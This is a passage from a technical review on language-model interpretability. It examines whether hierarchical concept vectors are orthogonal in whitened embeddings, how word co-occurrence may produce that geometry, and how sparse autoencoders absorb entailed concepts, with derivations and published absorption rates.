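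*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the whitened directions are meaningful. It used whitening to transfer concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models. A control that stretched the space by the same amounts along random directions did just as well (p = 0.95), and both beat plain alignment only about half the time. Because the test concerned translation, it bears on the causal inner product in general and not on hierarchy.

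High dimensionality cannot fully explain the parent–child angle, because unrelated parent and child vectors of equal length would give a cosine of about −0.71 instead of 0. In the blegg example, the right angle appears because token a is in both averages.

### Averages that share their words

Park and colleagues derive the effect in their Appendix G. They treat the shuffled embeddings as random vectors and represent each concept by the average of its words' vectors. Suppose again that 50 of the 250 animals are mammals.

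The quantity to compute is the dot product of the parent vector with the child vector minus the parent vector. Since the concept vectors are averages, this equals

(average projection of mammals onto the animal vector) − (average projection of all animals onto the animal vector),

where "projection" means the dot product. The right angle therefore amounts to a claim that mammals project onto the animal vector exactly as strongly as animals in general do.

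Random vectors satisfy this claim if every word contributes equally to the average. The animal vector contains 1/250 of each animal word's vector. If each word's vector has a squared length of 1,000 and we treat different words' vectors as perpendicular, every animal word has a dot product of 1,000/250 = 4 with the animal vector. The 50 mammal words are among those 250, so their average dot product with it is also 4, and the difference is zero.

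The cosine between parent and child follows from the same numbers. The animal vector has a squared length of 1,000/250 = 4, the mammal vector has a squared length of 1,000/50 = 20, and their dot product is 4. The cosine is

4 / √(4 × 20) = √(50/250) ≈ 0.45.

In the earlier thousand-word example, the labels forced a cosine of about 0.40. The two figures differ because the earlier concept vectors also subtracted the average of the words outside the concept.

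The value of 0.45 is also the ratio of the parent vector's length to the child vector's, as Theorem 8 requires. In the theory, a concept vector's length measures how strongly words belong to the concept. Here it depends only on how many words are averaged, because averaging more random vectors gives a shorter vector. The other parts of the theorem hold for the same reason. The vectors for two random lists inside the animal list have equal dot products with the animal vector, so their difference is perpendicular to it. In a nested chain of three lists, the step from the largest to the middle one is perpendicular to the step from the middle one to the smallest.

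Inclusion does not guarantee a right angle for every set of vectors. If the vectors for mammal words were much longer than those for other animal words, or more similar to one another, they would pull the animal average towards themselves and have larger projections onto it than the other animal vectors. In Gemma's embeddings before whitening, the same word lists did not give cosines close to zero, even though the inclusion relations were unchanged. The derivation therefore shows that a right angle can arise without the vectors encoding meaning, but it does not explain why the trained and whitened embeddings have one.

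### The reply and its controls

Park conceded in the forum reply that "our original experiments lacked sufficient baselines" and described the baselines the authors had since added. In one, they replaced each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept. In another, they shuffled the embeddings, which Park described as using random concepts with the same set inclusion. For example, a child concept might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent would contain those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

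The last control addresses inclusion directly. For every concept separately, the authors drew a random 70 per cent of its words and estimated the vector from those alone. A word in the mammal sample might then be missing from the animal sample, so the child's list is no longer a subset of the parent's. They measured the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector in each condition:

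| Embeddings and parent | All words | Independent 70 per cent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, true parent | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Shuffled, true parent | close to 0 | about −0.2 |
| Trained, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

The random parents were meant to test whether high dimension alone explains the right angle, and they show that it does not. But they remove both inclusion and meaning, so they cannot show which of the two produces the right angle. Lee and colleagues also point out that the test is easy to pass, because a random parent that is nearly perpendicular to the child cannot give a value near zero.

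Shuffling the embeddings separates inclusion from meaning, but when all words were used, the shuffled embeddings gave the same result as the trained ones. Park and colleagues' main evidence is therefore the comparison under independent sampling, where the trained embeddings kept the right angle and the shuffled ones lost it. The same was true of the steps in longer chains, such as animal to mammal and mammal to dog. Park and colleagues note that −0.2 is far from what chance would produce in so many dimensions, and conclude that the orthogonality reflects semantic structure.

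Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hierarchy. Park and colleagues formally define it using only subsets of words, so the shuffled lists are hierarchies too. They accept this in the appendix but write that the "natural semantic hierarchy" is their main interest. The experiment therefore has to detect something outside the formal definition.

### Where the −0.2 comes from

Partial overlap is enough to predict a negative cosine for the shuffled embeddings. In the example of 50 mammals and 250 animals, the samples contain 35 mammals and 175 animals. A word in the animal sample now has a dot product of 1,000/175, or about 5.7, with the animal vector. On average, 70 per cent of the sampled mammals (24.5 of 35) are also in the animal sample. The other 30 per cent contributed nothing to the animal vector, so their projections average zero. The mammal sample therefore averages 0.7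 × 5.7 = 4.0, which is 1.7 less than the animal sample.

To turn this into a cosine, divide by the lengths of the two vectors. The animal vector has a squared length of 5.7 and the mammal vector one of 28.6. The difference vector has a squared length of 28.6 + 5.7 − 2 × 4.0, or about 26.3. The cosine is

−1.7 / √(5.7 × 26.3) ≈ −0.14.

The result depends on the child's share of its parent's words. A child with half of its parent's words would give −0.24, and one with just under 40% would give the −0.2 that Park and colleagues report. So the drop in the shuffled curve follows from the sampling and carries no information about language. The trained embeddings did not show the same drop, and that does need explaining.

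A natural explanation is that mammal words share a direction. The average of 35 mammals then contains a common part, which is nearly the same for any sample of mammals, and a word-specific part, which varies with the sample. Only the word-specific part produces the negative cosine. If the common part is much larger than the word-specific part, the cosine stays near zero even when the samples share few words. The split-sample result is good evidence that different words in a category have something in common, as the held-out projections had already shown.

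### A parent with nothing of its own

The existence of a mammal direction does not imply that an animal direction exists. The calculation below, which is original to this report, shows what the result of the split-sample test would be if the parent vector were only an average of its children's vectors.

Suppose a parent has K child categories of equal size. The average vector of child i is m + dᵢ, where m is common to all the children and dᵢ is specific to child i. Let the dᵢ all have length d and be perpendicular to m and to one another. Assume each sample contains enough words to make word-specific noise negligible, and that the parent's sample shares no words with the child's.

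The parent's sample still contains members of every child category, so its average is m + (d₁ + … + d_K)/K. Its dot product with child 1 is

|m|² + d²/K,

because d₁ is perpendicular to every part except its own. The parent's squared length is

|m|² + K × d²/K² = |m|² + d²/K.

The two are equal, so the parent vector is exactly perpendicular to the child-minus-parent vector. This holds even though splitting the words leaves none in both samples, because the categories still overlap. The child's category makes up 1/K of the parent's average, just as a single word did before.

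The result holds for any length of m, including zero. Suppose a parent concept called "grab bag" consists of mammals, currencies, diseases, buildings and musical instruments in equal numbers. Each of the five has a real direction in a trained model, but they have almost nothing in common. Every mammal is in the grab bag by definition. The calculation predicts that the grab bag would pass the split-sample test, with a parent–child cosine of √(1/5), or about 0.45, even though there is no reason for a model to represent it.

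Part of the result is automatic even without the symmetry assumptions. If the children divide the parent's words among them without overlap, the parent's average is the size-weighted average of the children's averages. The same weighted average of the children's dot products with the parent therefore equals the parent's dot product with itself. This means the differences between child and parent have a weighted average dot product of zero with the parent, so only the spread of their individual cosines around zero is informative. Tight clustering means that the animal vector has about the same dot product with every kind of animal, which is part of what the theory claims, but the cosines for the grab bag would cluster tightly too.

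These derivations use averages. Park and colleagues instead use a discriminant estimator, which gives less weight to directions in which a concept's words vary widely. They chose it because projections onto the plain average scattered more, and they describe the two as similar. The two estimators agree when a category's words vary equally in every direction, which is roughly true of shuffled, whitened embeddings. They also agree in the model with K children if the words within each child vary equally in every direction, because the differences among the children are then perpendicular to the parent's average. Real categories are less regular, so the exact zeros and the −0.14 approximate what the published estimator would give.

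### Leaving the child out of the parent

A stricter test would estimate the animal vector without any mammals, from birds, fish, reptiles and insects, and then compare it with the mammal vector. In the model above, the parent's average becomes m plus the average of the other K − 1 children's own parts. Its dot product with the omitted child is only |m|², so any similarity between the two must come from the part that all the children share. With five children, the model predicts the following cosines:

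| Length of the shared part m | Parent with child − parent, child included | Parent with child − parent, child left out | Parent with child, child included | Parent with child, child left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero (the grab bag) | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| equal to d | 0 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| twice d | 0 | −0.11 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

If the child is included when estimating the parent vector, the right angle appears in every row and so cannot distinguish "animal" from the grab bag. Both cosines distinguish them once the child is left out. The cosine that tests for the right angle stays slightly negative even for a parent with a strong direction of its own, because the remaining children's own parts still lengthen the estimated parent vector, so zero is the wrong target for it. The plain cosine between parent and child is easier to interpret because it is zero when the children share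 nothing.

In the model, the dot product of two siblings is also |m|², so the similarity between siblings in the trained embeddings suggests that "animal" differs from an arbitrary set of words. The split-sample test does not provide this evidence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports that embeddings built from co-occurrence alone also pass the 70 per cent test.

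The closest published work to the leave-one-out test is Sakata and colleagues' study of middle layers, which used held-out branches. They computed each parent's vector from the activations for its own name, such as "Japan", instead of averaging the activations for places in Japan. Because the parent's vector is not built from its children's activations, its success cannot come from averaging over shared members. They did not measure the angle between vectors, which a leave-one-out test of the right angle would have to do.

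## The case that word co-occurrence produces the geometry

Gemma's trained embeddings passed tests that shuffled ones failed, so at least some of the geometry comes from training. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, proposes that this geometry arises because words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. A method that learns word vectors from such statistics will arrange them in a hierarchy. On this account, the structure is real and the model learned it, but the model does not need a hierarchy-specific mechanism, meaning a part of the network that handles "is a kind of" as a relation in its own right.

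### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table M with one row and one column for each word. P_ij is the share of nearby word pairs in a corpus that consist of words i and j, and P_i P_j is the share that chance would produce if words were scattered independently. The entry for the pair is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This measure of co-occurrence is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. It cannot exceed 2.

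The word2vec algorithm, from 2013, learns word vectors by distinguishing pairs of words that occurred near each other from random pairs. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved a close approximation of it exactly. They proved that training finds the vectors whose dot products best match the entries of M. These vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's coordinate on each dimension is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Training learns the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvectors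 with the largest eigenvalues follow a hierarchy, the embeddings do too.

### How co-occurrence falls with distance

Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only nouns listed in WordNet and counted pairs up to 16 nouns apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They also gave each word a single sense and a single parent, and kept only words that match one Gemma token, which left 11,735 words. The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the hierarchy. Bird is one link from animal, two from fish and four from flower.

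The theory assumes that M_ij depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows. From 5,000 sampled pairs at each distance from 0 to 6, Nava and Wyart fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). The curve's value for a word and its parent is 0.57, which means they appear together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. At two links the ratio is about 1.18, and at four it is about 1.01. The decline persisted among pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth, so it does not merely reflect how specific that ancestor is.

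The curve describes averages, and its error bars show how precisely those averages are known. Individual pairs may lie far from the curve, and the theorems do not account for those deviations. Distance also does not distinguish between kinds of relation. Bird is two links from both fish, which it excludes, and organism, which it entails. The theory gives both pairs the same value, so the dot product of two word vectors cannot show whether the words are nested or exclusive. Only the arrangement of the whole tree shows this.

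### The four-leaf tree

In the paper's running example, organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. For flower, tree, bird and fish alone, the fitted curve gives M a value of 1.967 for each word with itself, 0.166 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 0.014 for each pairing of a plant with an animal.

One pattern assigns +1 to flower and tree and −1 to bird and fish. Multiplying it by M changes the entry for flower to 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105. The entry for tree is the same, and those for bird and fish are −2.105. Every entry has been multiplied by 2.105, so the pattern is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The finer pattern, with +1 for flower, −1 for tree and 0 for the others, is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Bird and fish stay at 0 because each is equally far from flower and tree.

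Theorem 1 generalises this cancellation to any tree in which every word above the leaves has two children and all leaves are at the same depth. A word outside a branch is equally far from matching words in the branch's two halves, so a contrast between the halves cancels at every word outside the branch. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either varies only with depth or contrasts the two sides of a single branching point.

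Theorem 2 puts them in order. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern with the same sign on every word. For the contrasts, the leading eigenvalue at a higher branching point is at least as large as the one at a lower branching point. Using the fitted curve for the example gives these values:

| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue, leaves only | Eigenvalue, all seven words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
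| Shared by all | + | + | + | + | 2.16 | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Adding the three general words widens the gap between the broad split and the fine ones, because "plant" reinforces "flower" and "tree". After a first dimension that all the words share, the embedding separates plants from animals, then "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". The two fine splits have equal eigenvalues, so a real embedding can mix them.

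The proof that broad splits come before fine ones requires only that M depends on distance, so it holds even if co-occurrence rises with distance. If co-occurrence decays with distance, each leading contrast also puts a whole branch on one side. Without that decay, the leading contrast at the top of the tree could group "plant" with "bird" and "fish". WordNet's real branches are irregular, so the result holds only approximately for them.

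### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each of the 21 root words that had enough descendants. They computed word2vec's embeddings from the Wikipedia table instead of training the model, using the top 2,048 eigenvectors to match the number of dimensions in Gemma 2B. They then repeated the test on Gemma's whitened unembeddings.

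For each tree, the paper compares the space spanned by the first k predicted eigenvectors with the space spanned by the first k measured ones. Comparing spaces avoids penalising embeddings that mix splits with equal eigenvalues. The score is 1 if the spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space. The paper plots the scores but does not tabulate them. Both word2vec and Gemma scored above a baseline that reassigned vectors to words at random, and above a stricter one that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. For most of the 144 roots that could supply a smaller tree of seven words, scores also exceeded the stricter baseline.

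Set inclusion cannot explain this result, because each word contributes one vector and no vector is an average over a list that contains another list. However, trees from the same root share many words, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of trees.

The theory matched the networks' internal activations much less closely than it matched their fixed word vectors. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words, such as "Cat", and took the activations from the middle layer. The scores still exceeded both baselines.

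Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' estimator, with its independent 70 per cent samples, to a set of synthetic co-occurrence embeddings. They built these embeddings from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances, so the hierarchy was there from the start. The right angle approximately held for true parents but not for random ones, with more scatter than in Gemma. This result shows that perfectly tree-shaped co-occurrence would be enough to produce the near-right angle. Showing that Wikipedia's noisier counts are enough would require running the estimator on the embeddings from the Wikipedia table. The right-angle test is also easy to pass, since a parent vector that is only the average of its children's vectors can pass it.

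Park and colleagues' theory predicts an exact right angle, so any departure from it counts as error, whereas the co-occurrence theory predicts small departures even without noise. If the departures measured in Gemma matched those the co-occurrence theory predicts for each concept, that would favour co-occurrence.

### What a statistical origin rules out

These results are evidence that the geometry is not purely a labelling artefact, because the Wikipedia embeddings follow the hierarchy in a test that set inclusion cannot affect. They also weaken the case that the geometry reflects something special to language models, since a table of word counts produces much of it.

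Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments do not establish this, because although co-occurrence can produce the geometry in one kind of embedding, a similar arrangement in Gemma could have other causes as well. A direct test would train language models on text with altered co-occurrences and check whether the geometry changes.

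The closest existing experiment is in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains that the vectors for the twelve months form a circle because how often two months appear together depends on the time between them. When the researchers deleted every entry for a pair of months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carried enough information to restore it. If hierarchies behave the same way, removing every passage that mentions both "mammal" and "animal" might barely change the geometry, because thousands of other words would still reflect the relation. The direct test would then be harder to run, since deleting a few kinds of sentence would not be enough.

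Other papers also link geometry to co-occurrence. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives relations such as king − man + woman = queen from word co-occurrence that depends on discrete attributes like gender. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that month-related features inside a network are arranged according to how often they are active together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach from pairs of words to contexts and the words that follow them.

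That extension has a limit, because most long contexts occur only once in training. If two contexts have no next word in common, the model has no direct statistical reason to represent them alike. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this case in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers and artificial languages. In one language, 800 inputs such as "768 dark_red small_circle" each had one of eight labels, such as "red_circle". The labels did not indicate that "red_circle" was related to "red_square". Even so, early in training the models represented inputs as more similar if they shared a colour or shape. With enough capacity and training time, this structure faded and the representations of different labels became about equally far apart.

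Semantic geometry therefore does not require shared next words, but simpler statistics may still produce it. In this language, "dark_red" and "light_red" both precede the same four labels, so the two words can still be grouped by their individual counts, even though whole inputs with different labels share no outcome.

Estimating the parent vector without the child would not show where the structure comes from either, because co-occurrence embeddings would also pass that test. On the fitted curve, the value for bird and fish is about 12 times the value for bird and tree, so an animal vector estimated without any birds should still resemble the bird vector.

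Evidence of a mechanism has to come from how the network uses the information, so Sakata and colleagues' interventions, which changed the parent that a model named, are more relevant here than any angle between word vectors. Sakata and colleagues found that the information occupied roughly 150 to 250 dimensions in models with thousands, and that information about different domains, such as places and organisms, occupied different subspaces with a similar internal arrangement. A single general "is a kind of" direction would not produce separate subspaces. But even a successful intervention does not show where the structure came from, because a model can use information that it first learned from co-occurrence.

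### Whether definitions shape the text

Co-occurrence depends partly on meaning. People write "dogs and other mammals" partly because dogs are mammals by definition. They also write about fur and vets near both "dog" and "cat" because of facts about those animals. Definitions can therefore affect the geometry through what people write, as well as through a researcher's labels. Shuffling the embeddings removes the effects that both definitions and facts have through the text, so it cannot separate them.

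Research on whole sentences shows that the link between entailment and co-occurrence depends on how people write. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that co-occurrence probabilities would reveal entailment if speakers always avoided redundancy. Someone who has said "I have two cats" would rarely add "I have a cat", so an unusually low probability for the second sentence would suggest that the first entails it.

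Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested this with probabilities from models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The probabilities predicted entailment better than chance, but on the broad collections of sentence pairs the relation was the opposite of what the theory predicted, with entailed sentences tending to be more likely. Sentences whose entailments depended on "and" or "or" mostly followed the original theory. A likely reason for the reversal is that people repeat themselves, for example when they explain or summarise. After manual checks, the researchers found that 0.24 per cent of sentences in a Wikipedia sample and 1.88 per cent in a news sample followed logically from the sentences before them. They estimated that the proportion would be below one in 10,000 if speakers avoided redundancy.

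Meaning therefore affects which words appear together, but the same definition could raise or lower co-occurrence depending on why people are writing. A model that learned only co-occurrence would be most likely to go wrong where usage and definition differ. Sakata and colleagues give one possible example from Llama 3.1 8B. Their linear maps correctly placed "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group containing whales and dolphins, but at the next level up chose fish instead of mammal. The study kept only relations that the model answered correctly, so the model could apparently give the right answer even though the maps produced the wrong one from its activations. Comparing errors on a larger set of such words with the words' co-occurrence counts would show whether the errors follow the text or have some other cause.

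## The case that sparse autoencoders distort entailed concepts

The disputes about geometry concern concept vectors that researchers estimate from labelled words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels, so overlapping word lists cannot affect its latents. Entailment can still affect them, because an activation that contains the child concept also contains the parent. This can cause the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, in which the child's latent represents both concepts and the parent's latent does not fire. A latent that seems to stand for "starts with S" may then fire on "sand" and "sister" but not on "short".

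### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "sand" is p and the activation for "short" is p + c.

An SAE with one latent per concept rebuilds "short" by firing both latents at 1. The usual sparsity penalty, L1, adds up the activity of all latents, so the penalty here is 2. A single latent with the unit-length decoder direction (p + c)/√2 can rebuild the same activation by firing at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty differs, and it favours the merged latent.

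The SAE still needs a separate latent for "sand", and that latent must stay silent on "short". Encoder weights of p − c achieve this, because their dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The full solution is:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − c | words that start with S, except "short" | p, "starts with S" |
| Child | √2 × c | "short" | (p + c)/√2, "short" and "starts with S" together |

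The parent latent's decoder direction is exactly right, and the child latent fires on the right word. The errors are in the parent's encoder and the child's decoder, so a researcher who names latents by the words they fire on could easily miss them.

The merged latent doesn't reduce accuracy, but only because of the entailment. If "short" could occur without starting with S, its activation would sometimes be c alone, and the child latent would wrongly add p, for a squared error of 1. By definition, no example can be "short" without starting with S, so researchers also have no counterexamples when they test a probe.

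Absorption can also reverse the relation a researcher would infer. Suppose the parent is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent, like the animals and mammals in the thousand-word list, whose labels had a correlation of 0.40. After full absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 per cent of inputs and the child latent on the other 5 per cent. They never fire together, and their correlation is about −0.11, so the two concepts look mutually exclusive. Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, even though p and c are at right angles. This correlation and cosine result from the SAE's training objective and don't describe the network.

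### The proof and the toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. They measure absorption by a number δ, from 0 for none to 1 for full absorption. The parent latent's encoder weights are p − δc, and the child latent's decoder vector is c + δp. When both concepts are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. Together they reconstruct (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ. The sparsity penalty is 2 − δ, so more absorption lowers the loss, provided that the child concept sometimes occurs.

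In this version the penalty falls to 1 rather than 1.41, because the child's decoder vector grows to a length of √2. SAE training normally keeps decoder vectors at length 1, since otherwise an SAE could reduce its penalty by lengthening them and firing more weakly. With that restriction the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the proof holds with a smaller reduction. *HiPACE* (2026) derives the penalty strength at which a related kind of merging gives the lower loss.

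The proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that training finds them. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial activations made from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25 per cent of the activations and each of the others in 5 per cent. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, but kept its overall frequency at 5 per cent. The new SAE learned the absorbed solution for features 0 and 1 and still represented features 2 and 3 correctly. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so it must have caused the absorption.

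Absorption was less complete under more realistic conditions, in which the strength of the parent feature varied. The merged latent could no longer supply the right amount of the parent feature, so the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

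In another test, the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 alongside the child, compared with 1.00 on its own. A milder form of absorption therefore does not require strict entailment, and a factual relation that almost always holds could also produce it. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in an SAE that was limited to an average of two latents per input. Under that limit, merging two concepts into one latent leaves room for another latent to fire.

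### The word "short" in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to test SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word and compared each probe with the best-matching latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The probes always had higher F1 scores.

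One SAE in layer 3 had 16,000 latents, with an average of 59 active at a time. Latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

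To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers ablated (switched off) one latent at a time and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

That result alone would not establish absorption, because latent 1085 also carries other information about the word "short", which the model might have used to derive the spelling. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's contribution and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model therefore used the "starts with S" part of the latent, as the absorption account predicts.

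This is strong evidence, but it concerns a single word. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the intervention supports absorption for one latent in one dictionary. The real case is also much less extreme than the toy model. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the parent direction, compared with 0.71 for the toy model's merged latent. Latent 1085 presumably also carries many other facts about "short".

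### How the original metric counts cases

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first chose the main latents for each letter. There can be more than one, because of feature splitting. For example, one SAE had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. They added another latent whenever it raised the F1 score of a small probe by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the full probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. Such a word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect meets two conditions:

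- its cosine with the probe direction is above 0.025
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers applied this to the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The absorption rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, but showed no clear pattern across layers. Both trends fit the theory, since a wider dictionary has more room for specific latents such as "short", and stronger pressure for sparsity makes merging more beneficial.

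They chose the three thresholds by inspecting the data, and report that a range of values around each gives similar results. The cosine threshold is very lenient, however, so the ablation test mostly determines which latents count as absorbing. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly one random latent in nine would pass the cosine threshold. They describe this threshold as a filter that takes little compute, and most of the absorbing latents they found had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15.

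Because the metric relies on ablation, it also applies only through layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model moves the first-letter information from the word to the position where it will output its answer, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect after that.

Chanin and colleagues expect their absorption rate to be an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they don't estimate false positives, so any overcounting is unmeasured.

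### Measured rates

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, includes a revised absorption metric that works at every layer. The revised metric drops the ablation and allows for partial absorption and for several absorbing latents. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), a latent counts as absorbing only if it supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction and passes the old cosine threshold of 0.025.

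SAEBench reports two measures of absorption, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) explains. The mean absorption fraction is the share of the letter's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones, averaged over words. The full absorption rate is the share of words for which the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies most of the direction.

Three papers report measurements. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) examines how deleting some of a model's weights affects SAEs, and reports scores for the intact models as a baseline. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) compares standard SAEs with a new design. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 SAEs from SAEBench on about 169,000 tokens.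 Half of these SAEs are ReLU SAEs, the original kind with an L1 penalty, and half are Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K highest-scoring latents on each token.

| Study | Model and SAEs | Mean fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupte and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Gupte and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Gupte and colleagues | Mistral-7B, three layers | 42.9% | 41.5% |
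| Dalili and Mahdavi | Mistral-7B, layer 8 | 66.1% | 17.0% |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Top-K with 65,000 latents, 20–40 active | not given | 22–32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | not given | at most 7.8% |

The rates vary too much for any one of them to represent SAEs in general. Both studies apparently used Mistral-7B SAEs from the same public collection, yet one found the two measures nearly equal and the other found them 49 points apart. The choice of layers may explain part of this difference. The GPT-2 result needs particular caution because, as Gupte and colleagues note, SAEBench warns that the metric is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters, and GPT-2 Small has far fewer.

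In Gemma-2-2B, full absorption averaged 5.9 per cent in layers 9 to 17 and 13.7 per cent in layers 18 to 25. The original metric could not have measured the later layers. But by those layers the model has already moved the letter information elsewhere, so the higher figure describes how the SAE divides up the activation and is weak evidence of which latents the model uses to spell.

Trends in measured absorption are more consistent than its absolute levels. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types and found that absorption decreased as more latents were active. It increased with dictionary width, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which has a nested design. Nobody has checked the absorption metric's reliability as thoroughly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other SAEBench evaluations and concluded that researchers should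 stop using two of them. It left out absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

### Beyond spelling

First letters are an unusual test case because they are a small set of concepts about spelling, while most concepts discussed in interpretability are about meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the measurement to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours, animals and US cities, using ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, the mean absorption fraction for three kinds of standard SAE was between 46 and 55 per cent. For the BatchTopK SAEs it was 55 per cent, about twice the figure for first letters.

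These families are closer to the relation between "mammal" and "animal", so the result suggests that spelling is not a special case. But the result comes from one layer of one small model, and for one kind of SAE the standard deviation across three training runs was 18 points.

The families may also score highly because some concepts occupy several dimensions, as Dalili and Mahdavi argue. The months, for instance, form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. A single latent has only one decoder direction and cannot cover a ring, so other latents would have to contribute even without a sparsity penalty. The new design replaces single latents with groups that can each span up to six dimensions. It reduced mean family absorption to 24 per cent, but the figure rose to 43 per cent when groups were limited to two dimensions. That limit made little difference for first letters (11 against 14 per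 cent). So part of what the metric counts as absorption in concept families probably reflects the shape of the concept rather than entailment.

### Misses that nothing absorbs

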